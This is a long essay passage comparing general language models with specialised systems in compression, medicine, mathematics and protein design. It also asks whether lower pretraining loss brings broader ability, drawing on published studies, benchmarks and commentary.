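The researchers cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, until they had a gigabyte of data. They built a similar dataset from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, after reducing each sound sample from two bytes to one.

Chinchilla accepts only text, so "Language Modeling Is Compression" converted each byte to a character. There were only 128 characters for 256 possible byte values, so the paper halved each value and stored the lost bit separately. These stored bits alone take up an eighth of the raw size. Chinchilla then predicted the text, and arithmetic coding used its predictions to produce a compressed file. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn the regularities of each 2,048-byte patch from the patch itself.

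| Compressor | Image patches, % of raw size | Speech, % of raw size |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 |

(The figures leave out the size of the weights. The four conventional compressors worked on the whole gigabyte at once.)

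The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 70B better figures: 43.4 percent for images, against 58.5 for PNG, and 16.4 percent for speech, against 30.3 for FLAC on short pieces of audio. Both Chinchilla figures are 4.6 points lower than those in the detailed results, probably because the researchers counted some fixed overhead differently. In both sets of figures, the text model compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

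But PNG and FLAC were not strong baselines here, since LZMA2, the method behind the 7-Zip archiver, narrowly beat both too, without any special knowledge of pictures or sound. The small Transformer's result is also a reason not to expect too much from text prediction alone. Trained only on Wikipedia, the model more than doubled the size of everything else. The models that adapted to unfamiliar data were much larger and had been trained on much more varied text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety.

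Counting the weights reverses the result, as it did with Wikipedia. Chinchilla 70B saves about 105 megabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of images, so it would need to compress about 1.3 terabytes to make up for its 140 gigabytes of weights. A photo-sharing company has far more images than that, and could use the same weights for speech and text. The running time is a bigger problem. If each pixel took one token, compressing those 1.3 terabytes would take nearly six years on a machine performing 10^15 operations a second.

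Text models have mostly done worse in later tests. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the audio experiment with two Llama 2 models on music, speech and animal sounds, using both one-byte and two-byte samples. FLAC compressed better in all but two cases, both with one-byte samples. On a music collection, FLAC shrank the data by a factor of about 3 and the language model by about 3.5. On a set of short speech recordings, FLAC saved nothing, while the language model shrank the data by a factor of about 1.8. Delétang and colleagues had therefore tested speech under the conditions that best suit a text model. Moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters barely helped and often made compression worse. Llama 2 was three years old by then, so the results are weaker evidence about current models.

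Text models have trouble with full images as well. According to *DualComp* (2025), a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters needed 5.18 bits per byte to compress a standard set of photographs, or about 65 percent of the raw size. Part of the difficulty, as *LUMI* (2026) explains, is that a language model reads and predicts pieces of text, while an image compressor needs exact probabilities for pixel values, so somebody has to build a translation between them.

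Small networks trained on several kinds of data at once look more promising. *OmniZip* (2026) describes one that compressed LibriSpeech 15 to 23 percent better than FLAC. Although DualComp's own network shares two-thirds of its parameters between images and text, it came third or fourth on every set of images in one comparison. A single model can therefore handle several kinds of data well if its training includes all of them. There is much less evidence that a model can learn about sound from text alone.

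### Finance, medicine and the life sciences

In professional work, which depends mostly on text, specialised language models quickly lost their lead to general ones. In March 2023 Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on data that was about half financial. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and researchers who compared the two models' scores later that year found GPT-4 ahead on most of the financial tasks. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5 percent on questions in the style of the US licensing examination. Six months later, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 by prompting it better, without giving it any extra medical training.

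These comparisons don't show whether a specialised system does better for the same effort, because OpenAI almost certainly spent far more computing power on GPT-4 than Bloomberg spent on its model. But OpenAI, unlike Bloomberg, could spread the cost over customers in every profession.

The most detailed recent comparison in medicine is *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, and a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. At each step, a doctor or a machine can ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and answers the requests. This is harder than a multiple-choice exam, where the question already contains every relevant finding.

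*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of clinical experts. The simulated experts propose diagnoses, argue over them and weigh the likely value of each test against its cost.

Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the main results. MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of the journal's cases. Doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches were right on 36 percent, and doctors without references on 22 percent. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

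The doctors were generalists working alone. In a hospital, specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, so the study doesn't show that the system is better than the people who would treat these patients. The 1979 evaluation of MYCIN was a harder test because it compared the system with specialists in its field, but it covered only ten cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

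General models fill every role in MAI-DxO, although it may look like a collection of medical specialists. Microsoft ran it with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results and that much of the improvement came from stronger base models.

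In the 2025 paper, the panel raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by 11 percentage points on average. If the gain was similar in the later study, a general model on its own would have scored about 72 percent, and what Pachocki calls harnessing would account for about an eighth of the final score. This estimate is rough and covers only one kind of task, and the strongest models may have gained less than the average.

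Extra training in one field can still improve a strong general model. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biology and drug discovery. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations it beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 across chemistry, protein understanding and experimental design. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, it scored 75.1 percent against 73.2 percent for GPT-5.4. A gain of a couple of points is useful in drug research, but tuning a general model to get it is very different from building a separate system for each profession.

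### Mathematics

A specialised prover writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Because this program accepts only valid proofs, developers can train the prover by trial and error without human markers. DeepMind used this approach in AlphaProof in 2024. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

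A year later general language models caught up. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limits. DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematics and some general advice about olympiad problems.

Specialised provers did about as well in 2025. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, produced computer-checked proofs of five problems, and none of these systems solved the sixth. Anyone who wanted a guarantee of correctness had reason to prefer the formal proofs, because experienced mathematicians had to check the English ones.

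General models have since solved problems much harder than those in school contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The same model also leads in software engineering and cybersecurity, and it has helped to solve long-standing open problems.

FrontierMath problems require definite answers, while a prover takes a precise statement and returns a proof, so the two kinds of system are not being compared directly. But a general model can also use a proof checker as a tool, and then a separate prover is worth having only if it is cheaper to run or finds proofs that the general model misses. The checker itself remains a small, hand-written program, because a network that is only usually right would not be an acceptable replacement.

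### Folding and designing proteins

AlphaFold is the strongest case for specialisation. DeepMind built it to predict a protein's folded shape from the order of the amino acids in its chain. In a blind international test in 2020, its second version reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. The organisers regard scores around 90 as roughly comparable to laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold gets much of its information by comparing related proteins from different species. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 95 touch when the chain folds. A mutation that makes one of them larger may spoil the fit unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. A network given thousands of related sequences can use this pattern to infer that the positions are close together in the folded protein. DeepMind also had about 170,000 measured structures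 to train on and built some knowledge of geometry into the network's design.

This task is close to ideal for a specialised system because the question is precise, laboratories have supplied the right answers for decades, and most of the useful data is in a form that rarely appears in ordinary writing.

By late 2026, people online were predicting the end of specialised protein models. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang cites a benchmark in which general models beat the best automated methods from the early folding contests. That is a low bar, since those methods long predate AlphaFold. Ouyang also tested the frontier model Mythos 5.1, checking its reasoning for signs of memorised structures, and attributes such successes to recall.

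Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, set coding agents the same task on a standard set of proteins under fixed time limits. According to the summary published alongside the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Looking up similar proteins is legitimate, and AlphaFold also depends on related sequences, but lookup helps least with a protein unlike anything in the databases.

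Protein design works in the other direction, from a desired function to a new protein. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general models could design structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The first laboratory experiment tested binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five targets and designed the three-dimensional shapes of possible binders. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets.

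凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this 10.9 percent success rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used partly different sets of targets and some targets are much easier than others. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes per target, so two targets account for 26 of the 35 successes. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have achieved alone.

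A second experiment started from antibodies that already worked. The models generated 182 new sequences for the loops that small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of the resulting antibodies, or 70 percent, still bound it. Modifying a working antibody is easier than designing a new one, but it is useful because drug developers often want to change an antibody without losing its effect.

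The computer tests were more favourable to the general models. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a fixed piece of structure, 43.7 percent of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, against 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how small molecules attach to proteins in 93 percent of cases, against 50 percent for DiffDock-L, a specialised program. But oaoage notes that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks, and that OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task.

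RFdiffusion, which dates from 2023, is also no longer the best available specialist, so a general model that beats it may still be behind the specialists of 2026. MIT's *Introducing BoltzGen* presents a newer model that designs binders and predicts structures, and several academic and industrial laboratories have tested its designs. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that ESMFold2, an open-source folding model, has produced an atlas that greatly enlarges the known range of protein structures.

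Anthropic took a different approach three months before OpenAI's announcement. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes giving Claude a single prompt that explained how to run a design campaign but did not specify a sequence for any target. Claude then chose and ran specialised programs, including a later version of RFdiffusion. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of about 22 to 35 percent. The work used 12,500 hours on H100 graphics processors.

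Those are the best hit rates of the three, though again the targets differ. Horsman thinks Claude supplied the organisation and the specialised models supplied the knowledge of proteins. Wilke had wondered how Claude could outdo human experts with the same tools. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) now gives most of the credit to ESMFold2, which the prompt told Claude to use for scoring its designs and which few people in the field had adopted yet.

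### A general model on a specialist's own ground

These protein experiments mix reasoning, remembered facts and external tools. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) reports a cleaner test, because general and specialised models do the same prediction task. Protein language models learn to predict the next amino acid in a chain, much as ordinary language models predict the next token. Tu gave both kinds of model the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and scored their predictions of what came next.

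Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the test, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched the largest, which has 10 billion parameters. When Tu shuffled the proteins, the two Claude models could no longer predict them, so they had learned more than which amino acids are common. The models also succeeded with 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relatives.

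Tu concludes that Anthropic trained these Claude models on protein sequences in bulk, and the evidence is good. Like protein language models, Claude did better on larger protein families, even among families with no scientific papers about them. Training on text about biology could not explain that pattern. The GPT models tested, including GPT-6.2, showed no such ability.

This is a better result for general prediction than Chinchilla's compression of speech, but for a different reason. Chinchilla applied what it had learned from text to sound, whereas Claude apparently learned about proteins from protein data. A specialist's advantage in data therefore lasts only until the developer of a general model adds the same data, and Claude can apparently still write software after training on it. However, the test covers only prediction of the next amino acid, which falls short of determining a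 protein's folded structure or designing a working drug.

### What favours each kind of system

Abundant data in an unusual format gives a specialised system a head start, as happened with AlphaFold. How long the lead lasts depends on whether developers of general models think the field is worth the effort, as they evidently did with proteins. A company with private records of failures in one type of turbine may keep its advantage much longer, because nobody else can train on them.

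An exact simulator or checker also helps, because a narrow learner can use it to produce its own training data. In chess, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules in 2017, played against itself and was beating Stockfish within hours. Stockfish evaluated positions using rules and numbers that people had tuned over years. A general model could practise with the same simulator, and general models do learn mathematics from problems with checkable answers. But each practice game takes far more computation for a huge network than for a small one, and most of what the huge network has learned is of no use in chess.

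The most lasting advantage of specialised systems may be that they need less computation per query. A phone recording a voice memo has to compress thousands of samples a second on battery power, which FLAC can do but a model with 70 billion parameters can't, however well it predicts. This advantage also matters when screening millions of candidate molecules, but it matters much less for a difficult diagnosis, where a few dollars of computing is trivial compared with the cost of a scan.

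General models are strongest when a problem needs knowledge that a system's designers couldn't list in advance. A diagnosis may depend on the patient's job, a recent journey or the ingredients of a herbal tea. Financial analysis also needs this kind of knowledge, since almost any kind of news can move a share price. The financial half of BloombergGPT's training data gave it more knowledge of finance, but the questions also required knowledge of other subjects.

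Many jobs combine these features. Designing a drug requires both fast, accurate predictions about molecules and judgment about which target to pursue, so it makes sense for a general model to run specialised ones. Tyler expected general systems to build the narrow systems people need, but in Anthropic's experiment the general system mostly chose well among narrow systems that people had already built.

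None of this gives much support to the old idea of an expert system. AlphaFold, RFdiffusion, ESMFold2 and AlphaZero all learned from data or practice, although people designed their networks with the task in mind. Some specialised systems are also products of the prediction route on a smaller scale. When OpenAI developed GPT-4b micro, a model specialised in proteins, perplexity and protein benchmark results improved predictably with model size and data, as in language models. Hand-written programs such as FLAC and proof checkers are still better where the task is narrow and speed or certainty matters most, but no one expects to reach general intelligence by adding more of them.

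Written expertise has survived in the prompts given to general models. Horsman describes Anthropic's protein prompt as about 30,000 tokens of practical advice on which tools to use and when, how designs tend to fail, and which scores to trust. MYCIN's developers spent years getting similar advice from physicians, but they had to turn every piece of it into a formal rule, while a protein designer can now write it in English for a model that has already learned what most of the words mean.

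## Does better prediction bring broader ability?

Claude learned about proteins from protein data, which shows that a general model can improve at whatever its developer adds to the training set. Advocates of the prediction route also expect a model that gets better at predicting text or code to get better at answering questions, writing programs and solving problems. Comparing many models can show whether prediction and ability improve together. Showing that better prediction causes the improvement, or that it is enough without further training, requires other evidence.

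### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how well 31 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, compressed web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. Each collection held roughly 100 million characters of the newest text available, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it. The researchers then tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

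Average score and average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping line. The best-fitting line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, and rewording the prompts can change a score by as much. The 19 general-purpose models took all the tests, while the other 12, which specialised in code or mathematics, took only those in their own field. Within each field the correlation was about −0.95.

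The link between compression and test scores was much weaker when the text and the tests came from different fields. Compression of web pages was a poorer predictor of mathematics scores, and compression of code was a poorer predictor of general knowledge scores. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone. The study therefore supports the claim that models that predict code well can write code, but it gives much less support to the claim that they are good at everything. On this evidence, a developer who wants broad ability has to lower the loss on broad data.

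Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than expected from how well they compress text. Huang and colleagues found signs that Qwen's pretraining data included problems from the benchmarks, so they left these models out of the mathematics results. Excluding them was reasonable, but it also removed an example of higher scores without better prediction.

In a follow-up on newer code models, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a different relationship. When they repeated the original test, they saw no clear correlation, partly because base models often produce unusable answers. On one programming benchmark, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers were empty once the testers had extracted the code. The researchers gave every model a little extra training on fewer than 5,000 correctly formatted examples, after which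 StarCoder2-3B left one answer empty. They also tested more programming languages and more kinds of task, including repairing and explaining code.

The correlation was then −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. In that relationship, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by equal factors. If one reduction raises a score from 20 to 30, an equal reduction then raises it from 30 to 45. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve fitted individual tasks less well than it fitted their average.

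StarCoder2-3B's empty answers are a small example of prediction being insufficient. The model had evidently learned a good deal about programming, but it needed a very small amount of further training before it output programs.

A correlation across models also can't show what causes what. Models with lower loss tend to be larger, have better data and come from richer companies, and any of these might explain their better scores. Du (2024) offers some evidence against size as a separate cause. On 12 datasets, pretraining loss predicted a model's performance regardless of its size or how much data it had trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below the same threshold. If that holds more widely, a developer could lower a model's loss for some time before the model quite suddenly gained a particular ability.

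### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pachocki's essay lets us look for the same relationship in frontier models, though only for one company and one kind of data. OpenAI measured its base models on code from its own repositories that it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main figures and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token, and the other columns follow from that.

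| Base model | Loss in nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 1.15 | Below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematical problems |

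A fall in perplexity from 2.48 to 2.14 is a difference of 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 15 nats over 100 tokens. The newer model therefore gives a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it, but the compressed file is only about 16 percent smaller.

Pachocki cites the timing of the mathematical results as evidence that the lower loss mattered. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread just after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The timing is suggestive, but this before-and-after comparison has no control. A company that adopts a new base model usually gives it new post-training too, so the results can't be credited to the lower loss alone.

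Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss may well be a sign that a model is getting more capable in general, but it hasn't helped anyone predict what the model will be able to do.

In an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. The lines meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year, and afterwards by 0.156, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that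 METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

The older rate is an average over very uneven progress. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08 nats, which would have taken more than three years at 0.022 nats a year but took much less time. There was almost no further drop until 2026, except with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model.

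### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, but this may not be a serious problem, since Huang and colleagues found that their correlation stopped improving beyond about 3 million characters. A bigger worry is that one company's internal code is a narrow sample, and compression in one field is a weaker guide to ability in others. It would also help to know whether language models wrote any of the code. Xuyang's group excluded such code from its test data because a model may predict the output of related models unusually well. If OpenAI's models wrote part of the test set, later OpenAI models could have the same advantage.

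OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also distort the comparison, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for it. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's loss is 0.91 nats per token, or 910 nats in total. The new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens. If a newer model's loss is also 0.91 nats per token, its total is 819, so it compresses the file 10 percent better even though its published loss is the same. That gain would be larger than the 8 percent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reporting bits per character, as Huang's group did, would remove this doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more generally that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

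Nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go, either. If the minimum is 0.6 nats, GPT-4's loss was 0.31 nats above it, and the newer model has closed almost half of that gap. If the minimum is 0.3 nats, the newer model has closed only a quarter of the gap. Near the minimum, a tiny fall in loss could therefore represent a large share of the structure in the code that a model has yet to learn.

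The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but disputes what they show about the future. gw suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, starting with a model called Spud in about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the leading explanation.

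If gw is right, the steep line since February mostly reflects catching up. The loss fell by 0.15 nats between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, or about 0.04 a year, only twice METR's earlier rate. This is a good reason not to extend the steep line through 2027. But the catching up has no bearing on whether lower loss brings more ability, because a company that recovers from failed training runs still ends up with a better predictor.

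### Models that improved without predicting better

OpenAI has built models with about the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, such as GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scores about 127 and o3 about 149 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months after o3, scores 154. OpenAI gained the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 largely through reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to reason at length before answering.

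GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, and Mowshowitz points out that the same is true of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Yet anyone who has used both models in either pair would say that one is more capable than the other.

The industry's overall record fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete also sped up in 2024, by 40 percent. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

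Reinforcement learning is a more convincing explanation when companies are considered separately. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Some people attributed this later speed-up to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic took up later than OpenAI. The data are sparse and noisy, but this would explain both speed-ups in the same way.

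Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, divides progress more evenly between better prediction and other improvements. Models with the same perplexity have improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier. Taken at face value, this means that about half of the progress would have happened with no improvement in prediction. Prediction still has a large part in the rest, so the estimate is as much a problem for the view that pretraining has stopped mattering as for Pachocki's view.

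### Why the trends changed at different times

Techkoll reports that METR found no second acceleration in ability after the sudden fall in loss in 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, the MCI. The fall should have produced one if loss and ability are closely linked.

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | Nearly flat after GPT-4 | Steady rise |
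| Spring 2024 to early 2026 | Nearly flat, apart from GPT-4.5 | Rises almost twice as fast |
| From February 2026 | Falls four to ten times as fast as before | No matching change in trend |

In a note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model that has learned to plan, check its work and start again can improve its answer by writing more, while another model only rambles. The pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill, but the ECI and the MCI reflect it because both let a model write at length before it answers.

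From 2024, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of long answers, so scores rose while the loss stayed flat. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but overall scores could have kept rising at their old rate if the gains from longer answers slowed at about the same time. The METR researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than METR's reports.

Alternatively, the indices may have missed a real acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, also warns that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. An index built from benchmarks that the best models nearly always pass can register little further improvement. A rise from 149 to 154 may also represent a larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 127 to 132, so a constant slope doesn't prove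 that ability is growing at a constant rate.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which one has the better predictor.

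The steadier curve makes gw's account of OpenAI's failed training runs more plausible, since Anthropic apparently had no such gap to make up. It also shows that the long plateau was specific to one company rather than a general limit on pretraining.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased Anthropic's ECI scores while hardly changing the loss, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable.

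Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a company near the limit could keep its measured loss high by leaving some code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program later. A limit that covers only pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which would defeat the limit's purpose if reinforcement learning can produce the same dangerous abilities.

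According to KIberblick, the weaknesses Pachocki concedes in his essay include that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The two companies' chief scientists therefore agree that loss is an incomplete measure of ability, but they disagree about how much it misses and whether companies should still base limits on it.

Pretraining may still be important despite these results. GPT-4o and o3 were both built on strong base models, so we can't tell from comparing them what the same reinforcement learning would have done for a much weaker predictor.

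A better test of whether lower loss causes broader ability would be to give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare the results. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from 2023, in which Llama base models with lower loss did better at mathematics after fine-tuning. That evidence covers one family of models and one subject, and fine-tuning in 2023 was far less extensive than reinforcement learning is now. The large companies have the old base models and current training methods to run the experiment properly, but they haven't published one.

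### Measuring reasoning and agents in bits

Compression can still measure a model that reasons. The usual loss figure leaves out reasoning because developers calculate it by asking the model for each token's probability immediately, without letting it reason first. Compression theory doesn't require this. An encoder could let the model reason for an hour before each prediction, as long as the decoder ran the same model with the same random seed and reproduced the same reasoning. The extra reasoning would take time but add no bits to the compressed file.

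Suppose a page contains a multiplication problem followed by its answer. Without working it out, a model may give the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, so the answer takes about 10 bits to encode. After some reasoning, the model might be right nine times in ten, which reduces this to about 0.15 bits. Measured this way, better reasoning counts as better compression. A tester who samples many chains of reasoning has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms would let a few bad chains dominate the result.

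Better reasoning would still barely change the total for an ordinary page, because few tokens depend on an inference the way the train's arrival time did in the earlier example. A tester who wanted the measure to reflect reasoning would have to choose text full of difficult inferences, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Agents are harder to fit into this scheme because a task often has many good outcomes. Thousands of different programs may pass the same tests, for example, and the probability of any one of them is of little interest. The tester could use the agent's success rate instead. A task that it completes half the time would score 1 bit, and one that it completes 90 percent of the time would again score 0.15. But this is just a benchmark score on a logarithmic scale. The tester has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and check every outcome. Pachocki argued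 for perplexity partly because it avoids the problems of benchmarks, which models soon learn to pass.

What counts as a task can also change the result greatly. KIberblick describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that simulates work at a software company. The best coding agents pass almost two thirds of its individual tests but fully complete only 8 of its 101 tasks. In bits, that is about 0.6 per test and 3.7 per task for much the same work. Loss has the same limitation as the per-test score, because it averages over tokens and gives no extra weight to a mistake that makes the whole program useless.

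### Compression without pretraining

Large models all combine pretraining on terabytes of data with further training, so evidence from them never isolates the effect of compression. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu avoided both kinds of training with CompressARC, a program that solves puzzles purely by looking for a short description of each one. They described it in the paper *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* in December 2025.

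The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet designed to measure how well a system learns something new from very little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. One rule might be to surround each red square with blue, and another might be to crop the grid to its largest shape. The solver then gets one more starting grid and has to draw the grid that the rule produces.

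CompressARC begins each puzzle with a new neural network of about 76,000 parameters, set at random. The network turns a code, which is a list of noisy numbers, into all the grids in the puzzle. Training adjusts both the network and the code to reduce the sum of two quantities:

- the bits needed to specify the code, and
- the bits needed to correct the grids that the network produces from it.

The network needs fewer bits if it finds a rule that the pairs share than if it stores every square of every grid in the code, because one rule can account for many squares. The program isn't given the missing answer, so that answer adds nothing to the total. But the network still produces a grid in that position, and if it has found the right rule for the other pairs, it will usually apply the same rule there. After about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card, the program submits its two best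 guesses. Then it discards the network and starts again on the next puzzle.

CompressARC solved 20 percent of the puzzles in the evaluation set and about 35 percent of those in the easier training set. It could fill in patterns, crop pictures and connect dots with lines, but it failed at counting and at repeating an operation many times. The evaluation score is modest, but it is surprising that a network trained on a single puzzle can solve any of them.

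This is the best evidence here that compression can cause a system to generalise. The program's only objective was to reduce the description length. It had no body of text to remember, received no reward for a right answer, and never trained on another puzzle.

The success also depended on the network's design, which Liao and Gu tailored to coloured grids. The network treats all colours alike, and treats a grid and its mirror image alike, unless breaking that symmetry makes the description shorter. It also includes operations suited to finding lines and neighbouring squares. These choices are specialised knowledge, much like the models for tables and links in a Wikipedia compressor, and they make the right rules short enough to find. With a less suitable network, the shortest description that training could find might have been useless.

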